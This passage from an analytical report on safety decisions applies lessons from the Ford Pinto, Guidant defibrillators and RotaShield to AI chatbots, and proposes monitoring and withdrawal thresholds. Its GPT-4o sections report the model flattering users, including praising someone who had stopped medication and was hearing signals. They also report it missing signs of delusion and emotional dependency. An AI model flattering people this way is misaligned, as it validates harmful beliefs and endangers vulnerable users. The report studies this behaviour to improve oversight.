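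Schwartz did not clear Ford entirely, because the company had considered ways to protect the fuel tank for a few dollars a car and rejected them after weighing safety against cost. He also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was about average for a small car, but its record for fires from rear-end crashes was worse. An average for all crashes would have hidden this failure mode, as it would in the invented example.

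Richard Grimshaw, a badly burned teenager, and the family of another victim brought the best-known Pinto case in California. The judge kept the memo out of evidence, but crash tests and testimony about cheap fixes were enough for the jury to award Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A company that avoids summarizing its reasons in writing will still have test results, emails and former employees, but it will have no document that explains its decision.

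### How jurors react to careful analysis

The fear has some basis, though. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* attributes the award partly to GM's explicit comparison of the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

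Viscusi, an economist, tested how analyzing a risk beforehand affects punitive damages. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car accident in which the company either had or had not done such an analysis, and decided whether it should pay punitive damages. Even a sound analysis did not protect the company, and analyses that weighed risk against cost made punitive awards more frequent. Companies that put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, faced larger awards. Participants may have used that value as a starting point, thinking a penalty had to exceed it to have any effect.

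That result gives companies a bad incentive, since a carmaker that takes lives more seriously in its calculations can end up paying more. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the finding should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Pinto, but repeated the popular version of that story nine years after Schwartz had corrected it.

Later findings are a little more encouraging for companies. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. Model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards did not help, because participants seemed unable or unwilling to follow them. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges were less likely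 than ordinary citizens to misjudge risks or to expect a product to have no risk.

These experiments are only a rough guide to what would happen to the developer in the invented example. Reading a short scenario is very different from hearing weeks of evidence and arguing with eleven other jurors. The companies in the experiments also weighed lives against money, whereas the developer's record shows it mainly weighing injuries against injuries. Jurors may find that easier to forgive, especially if the company had paid for a safeguard, but the experiments don't show whether they would.

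If a developer rejects a safeguard because of its price, the record should state what the safeguard would have cost, how many injuries it would have prevented, and why the company thought the price too high. If the developer leaves out the cost to look better, a plaintiff will probably find out, and the omission will look like concealment. If an executive is unwilling to sign the explanation, the company should probably pay for the safeguard.

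### Meta's research on young users

A company that fears its own documents may soften or stop the research behind them. Former employees and plaintiffs accuse Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of doing this. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists and US authorities thousands of internal pages. According to one slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that many teenagers in the same research found Instagram helpful.

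In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate committee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that lawyers began to screen and shape such studies after Haugen's disclosures. Sattizahn also said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager reported that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta called the accusations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

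Court filings unsealed that November describe an older Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the plaintiffs, who include US school districts, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. They allege that it then ended the study without publishing the result. Meta replied that it had stopped because the method was flawed.

The criticism of the method could be right, because people who give up Facebook for a study know they are doing it, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But a flaw in a study of a serious harm is a reason to run a better study. If Meta had recorded the flaw, who decided to stop and what research would replace the study, outsiders could now judge whether its explanation was sincere. A decision record should therefore also cover decisions to end safety research, just as NASA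 managers must justify cancelling a test.

### Whether the law should protect safety analysis

Companies would probably write more candidly if courts could not use the record against them. Some industries already have laws that protect opinions about what went wrong but leave people free to prove the facts. In the United States, nobody may use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a suit for damages, although its factual findings are available. A 2005 federal law protects analyses that hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organizations, but not the patients' medical records.

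The argument for extending this protection to AI developers is that honest analysis benefits future users but exposes the company that produced it to punitive damages. Viscusi's results support this argument, since a company that analyzes a risk well can do worse in court than one that never analyzed it. Protection would also make it easier for a clinician to write "I think this will kill someone" without a lawyer asking for gentler wording.

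But injured people often have no other way to learn what a company knew. The GM ignition defect came to light largely because a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, obtained company documents and hired an engineer who discovered that GM had quietly changed the switch. Such discoveries would be much harder if companies could withhold such papers by labeling them safety analysis. American courts have mostly refused to create a general privilege for safety analysis, for this reason and because companies have other motives to examine their products. In 1992, a federal appeals court covering California held that a cruise line could not keep its routine safety reviews from an injured employee.

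Sending every sensitive document through a lawyer, as some companies do, won't necessarily protect the record from disclosure. Communications made to obtain legal advice are usually privileged, but the underlying facts are not, and a business decision doesn't become legal advice because a lawyer received a copy. And if only lawyers may read the record, the engineers and clinicians who could reduce the harm won't know what it contains.

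The case against a broad privilege is stronger than the case for one, but a narrow protection would be worth having. Injured people should still be able to obtain test results, harm estimates and records of rejected safeguards. A court could forbid lawyers to argue that a company deserves punishment merely because it compared risks and benefits. It could also have a judge rather than a jury set any punitive damages. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to file the completed record with a regulator before release, so that it could not write a flattering version after someone was hurt.

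## Continuing, restricting or withdrawing after release

Once people are using a system, the developer can keep it running, restrict it or withdraw it. OpenAI faced that choice repeatedly with GPT-4o between April 2025 and February 2026. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The makers of a heart device and of a vaccine made similar choices, with very different results.

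### GPT-4o: the April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The changes included training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports of what followed. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

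Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update was too eager to validate people and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's release process included no test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions but decided to trust the ratings, which it later called "the wrong call".

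Releasing the update was the wrong decision even given what OpenAI knew at the time. The company expected a "fairly subtle update", so most users would have lost little if it had spent another week writing a test for flattery, while people prone to delusions had much more at stake.

OpenAI responded quickly to the complaints. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. But it restored only a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The decision preserved those gains for most users but left people prone to delusions with a flattering chatbot until August.

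In those months, OpenAI could also have sent emotional conversations to a different model, as it began to do in September. It could have reminded people to take breaks, as its researchers had suggested after their study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a reminder barely inconveniences users, so it did not need strong evidence.

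After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests looked good. Six months later it released GPT-5.1 Instant with a worse score on emotional reliance, so the promise evidently left the company a lot of discretion. Georgetown Law was still asking in July who had approved the April update and what threshold it had needed to meet.

### GPT-4o: removal and return

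On August 4, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Three days later, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. The new model flattered people less, and psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

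Users protested so strongly that the next day Altman said paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o and OpenAI would track how many used it (Roth, 2025, *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it*). According to Futurism, he also wrote that so suddenly removing models people depended on "was a mistake", and that a small percentage of users could not clearly tell reality from fiction.

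Two studies examined posts with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. Many objected to losing the choice as much as to losing the model. Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270, so the studies show why committed users objected, but not how many people felt the same way or whether the model was good for them.

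Some users say GPT-4o saved their lives. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, describes Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says the chatbot talked him out of a suicide attempt, made his chronic pain easier to live with and encouraged him to reconcile with his parents. Nobody can tell what would have happened to him without it. The same is true of many people it seems to have harmed, and a developer shouldn't demand stronger proof of benefit than of harm.

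In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o and two later models, and had an automated grader score every reply out of 10.

| Average score, higher is better | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
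| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The results suggest that removing GPT-4o made people in crisis safer in one respect and slightly less safe in another. But Keeman and Keeman used their own company's grading tool, and their scripted users lacked the months of shared history with the model that may be much of what the protesters missed.

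OpenAI was reasonable to bring GPT-4o back for a time, because it had given no warning to the people who relied on it. But it gave access to the wrong group. Anyone who paid could use the model, including people who had never tried it, while attached users on the free plan lost it. OpenAI could instead have restored it only for existing users and set a closing date. It did restrict the model in late September, when it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch sensitive conversations to another model whatever the user had selected. That protected people in crisis and angered many of those who wanted GPT-4o left alone.

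### GPT-4o: retirement

In a livestream in late October, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone.

The announcement did not mention harm, but the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move people to safer models. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people briefed on the decision, but their account fits what Altman had said in October, and both this reason and the announced one may be true.

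The 0.1% figure is by itself a weak reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. It could mean anywhere from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had also kept the number down by limiting GPT-4o to paying users, who had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If 0.1% were too few people to matter, the 0.07% of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would be too few as well.

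Harm was the better reason to retire GPT-4o, although the public evidence for it is incomplete. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, it would probably dominate such a list even if it were no worse than other models. The lawsuits' claims that it caused deaths remain allegations. But OpenAI had its own measurements and a safer replacement, and if it really couldn't contain the harm, it was right to retire the model.

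People who relied on GPT-4o lost the most when it was withdrawn. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who said it made her more confident, feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer interface (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI kept a version of GPT-4o available there, without ChatGPT's safeguards. An announcement that explained the danger would have given these users a reason to be careful.

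### Guidant's heart defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes deadly. In 2002 the American manufacturer Guidant discovered that one of its models, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. Guidant changed the design that April and again in November.

Guidant did not recall the old stock. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors kept implanting about 4,000 devices without the full repair, including 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own inventory. The company reported the defect to the FDA but did not tell doctors or patients.

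By the spring of 2005, Guidant knew of 28 failures. In March, Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died of cardiac arrest, and his device turned out to have short-circuited. Two weeks earlier, another patient with a short-circuited device had survived cardiac arrest, according to The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant*. The defect became public in May, and Guidant recalled the device in June along with two models from its Renewal line. The company had received 14 reports of electrical failures in Renewal devices before it learned on May 30 that a patient had died, according to The New York Times' *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (2005).

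Guidant called the old stock a "highly reliable life-saving product" (Citeline), which was fair on average. About 24,000 people had received a Prizm 2, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan, and there were 28 known failures, or roughly 1 in 860. But nobody routinely examined defibrillators after patients died, so some failures probably went unnoticed. The average also didn't reflect a trend, since about half of the known failures had occurred after the start of 2004.

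Guidant argued that replacing a device was riskier than leaving it in. That may have been true for patients who already had one, but it didn't justify implanting more defective devices from stock. At 1 failure in 860, about five of the 4,000 devices would fail, and Guidant could have prevented those failures by exchanging its stock.

The panel's conclusions were severe, even though Guidant had commissioned it. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that a good overall failure rate must never take priority over a risk of preventable death. This principle makes sense if it applies only where a repair or replacement exists, as one did in this case. If "preventable" covered every death that withdrawing a product would avoid, no defibrillator could stay on the market.

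The panel also considered how many failures should oblige a company to warn doctors. It decided that a single failure could trigger a formal review if it threatened life, had a suspected cause and was likely to happen to other patients. It refused to set a minimum number for all cases, because the right response also depends on the defect and on whether failures are becoming more common.

Guidant later pleaded guilty to two criminal charges over what it had told the FDA. In January 2011 a court ordered it to pay a fine of about $254 million and forfeit another $42 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *US v. Guidant LLC*. The charges did not cover selling the old stock.

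### RotaShield

A withdrawal can also lead to deaths. RotaShield was an American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. In trials before its approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998 with intussusception listed on the label as a possible side effect.

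By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. A CDC study later estimated the risk at between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474 vaccinated infants, and other experts settled on about 1 in 10,000.

Each year, rotavirus killed a few dozen American children and put about 55,000 in the hospital. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, vaccinating all 4 million babies born each year would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions, most of them treatable. The vaccine would probably have done more good than harm even in the United States. But most American children with rotavirus recovered when given fluids, and many parents would not accept a serious risk to a healthy baby when the disease was so rarely fatal.

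The balance of risk and benefit was quite different in poorer countries. Rotavirus killed around half a million children a year worldwide, and in some places about 1 child in 200 died of it. If the vaccine had prevented half of the deaths in those places, it would have saved 25 of every 10,000 children vaccinated and caused about one bowel obstruction. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, the vaccine would have prevented about 25 deaths for each one it caused.

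Critics of RotaShield's withdrawal argued that a decision based on American conditions had led to deaths elsewhere. Health ministers could hardly offer children in their own countries a vaccine that the United States had rejected. Two safer vaccines became widely available only from about 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. RotaShield could have saved many children in the meantime, but the number is impossible to know because poor countries might have been unable to afford it and nobody had shown how well it worked in the poorest ones.

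Restricting the vaccine to younger babies might have worked too. A later analysis found that babies who got their first dose after three months of age accounted for about 80% of the related cases but fewer than 40% of first doses. Other researchers disputed that younger babies were safer, but if the analysis was right, an age limit could have removed much of the risk.

For a chatbot, this is a reason to separately consider groups or countries with little other help. It doesn't justify giving them weaker safeguards, because a company can usually send a software fix to every country at once.

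### What to monitor

The three cases suggest watching several things at once, because the measurements that respond fastest say least about injuries.

| What to measure | How soon it shows a problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies in crisis conversations, including those the classifier missed | About a week | Depends on how the company defines a bad reply |
| Complaints from users, families and clinicians | Days to weeks | Isolated people rarely have anyone to complain for them |
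| Very heavy use, and what happens to those users | Months | Heavy use may be a symptom rather than a cause |
| Serious injuries | Weeks to months | The company never hears of most of them |
| The benefit that justified the release | Weeks | Staff often stop checking it after launch |

The company should plot each figure for the vulnerable group over time. A chart by year would have shown Guidant's failures increasing, even though the total of 28 looked small. The last row matters because the approval depends on the alternatives as well as the update. If a rival offered equally good medical answers without the worse crisis replies, the case for the invented update would disappear even if its failure rate stayed the same.

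### A withdrawal threshold for the invented update

The decision record for the invented update already sets a quick alarm at more than 260 bad crisis replies in a week. Its other threshold, serious injuries caused by more than 1 in 200 bad replies, is harder to use because nobody can observe that rate directly. The company has to convert it into a number of known injuries before release.

With routing, the service gives people in crisis about 2,200 bad replies over the ten weeks that the approval lasts. If 1 in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, as the company guesses, there will be about 2 injuries. If 1 in 200 does, there will be about 11. If the company decides to act when it learns of a fourth injury, how well this works depends on how many of the injuries it hears about.

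| Share of injuries the company learns of | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of noticing if the true rate is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | More than 99% |
| Half | 3% | 80% |
| One in ten | Less than 0.1% | 3% |

A threshold of four is sensible if the company finds half of the injuries, but nearly useless if it finds a tenth. The company therefore has to look for injuries, for instance by asking consenting users how they are a week after a crisis conversation and by giving hospitals an easy way to report cases. It also has to compare these people with similar users who got a good reply, which adds uncertainty that the table leaves out.

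Even if the company hears of half the injuries, it would take about seven weeks to learn of four cases at a true rate of 1 in 200. It would detect a broken classifier much sooner from the weekly count of bad replies, so it needs both thresholds.

The company must also decide in advance how it will respond. If 1 in 200 bad replies leads to an injury, the update with routing would injure about 57 people in crisis a year, and the old version would injure about 52. Restoring the old version would prevent only about 5 of the 57 injuries and bring back about 21 from medical errors. The record still requires the company to restore it, because injuries among people in crisis are given extra weight. But such a result would show that both versions are far more dangerous than anyone thought, so when it restores the old version, the company should also protect everyone in crisis, for example by using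 short replies written by clinicians and offering a conversation with a person.

Myerburg and colleagues had good reason to reject a fixed minimum number of failures before acting, because a company could treat a threshold of four as permission to ignore the first three. The threshold should be the latest point at which the company must act, and a single well-documented case can justify acting sooner.

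### Who may stop the system, and whom to tell

The less an action harms users, the fewer people should have to approve it. In the invented company, the clinical lead should be able to make the classifier more sensitive, or restore the old version for everyone, at any hour without asking. Shutting down the whole chatbot would hurt many more people, so the chief executive should make that decision, within a day of a request. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and should require written evidence that the problem is gone and approval from someone other than the person who led the launch.

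Myerburg and colleagues recommended that Guidant set up an outside group of doctors, engineers, statisticians and patient advocates to advise on failures. They compared it to the board that monitors a clinical trial's results while the trial is running. Where the danger was obvious, Guidant was to act first and inform the group afterward. A chatbot company could use the same arrangement, provided the group sees the raw counts, not only a summary.

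The panel also held that doctors need to know how a device performs and that patients have a right to the information. Chatbot companies have no doctor between them and their users, so they must tell users themselves. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received the flattering replies in April 2025. Rolling back the model did not help anyone who had already stopped taking medication on its advice. In its public account, OpenAI promised better announcements in future but described no message to the people who had received the flattering replies.

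The hypothetical company could search for the model's worst replies and send each recipient a short correction that a clinician had checked. It should show the correction only inside the user's account, since a relative might read an email. It should also explain what went wrong to clinicians, crisis lines, businesses that build on the model, and any regulator it has a duty to inform.

### Withdrawing from people who depend on the system

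After the protests of August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, but users got 15 days' notice of its retirement. The model was retired the day before Valentine's Day, which some people in romantic relationships with it took as a cruel joke.

When a danger is urgent, the company should remove the dangerous behavior immediately and keep the rest running while people adjust. Once the behavior is removed, giving longer notice adds little harm. In the invented example, with routing in place, running the update for four more weeks would produce about 80 more bad crisis replies. These would cause fewer than 0.1 serious injuries by the company's best guess, and 0.4 at the withdrawal threshold.

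The company should first close the old system to new users. It can then tell existing users the withdrawal date and the real reason, let them save their conversations, and give them time to try the replacement alongside the old version. OpenAI moved existing chats to newer models automatically, which preserved the text but not the style of reply that many users cared about. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks some users may grieve as they would for a friend. The company should therefore offer heavy users a way to reach a person, and watch for signs of crisis for some weeks afterwards.

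Withdrawing the system from randomly chosen groups on different dates would also show whether withdrawal does harm. If people who had just lost GPT-4o had needed crisis help more often than those who still had it, OpenAI could have slowed the withdrawal and added support. Finding no difference would have been evidence against Lampret's fear.

### Signs that review has failed

- The company changes a threshold, or its definition of a failure, after bad results arrive.
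- Managers answer a warning about a specific danger with an average, as Guidant did.
- The company repairs new copies and leaves the defective ones in use.
- After a failure, the company goes back to the most convenient earlier version without checking whether that one was safe.
- A proposed safeguard disappears without anyone rejecting it, as OpenAI's break reminders did for months.
- Managers keep renewing a temporary approval while the promised repair never arrives.
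- The reason the company gives the public differs from the one its executives discuss.
- Reporters or bereaved families reveal a pattern that the company already knew about.

Changes to thresholds are the hardest of these to judge, because a company may honestly learn that its first limit was badly chosen. If clinicians discover that the grader has been marking good replies as bad, keeping the limit of 260 would lead to needless restrictions. The company should then ask the outside group to approve a new limit, publish the results under both limits, and follow the old one until the group decides.
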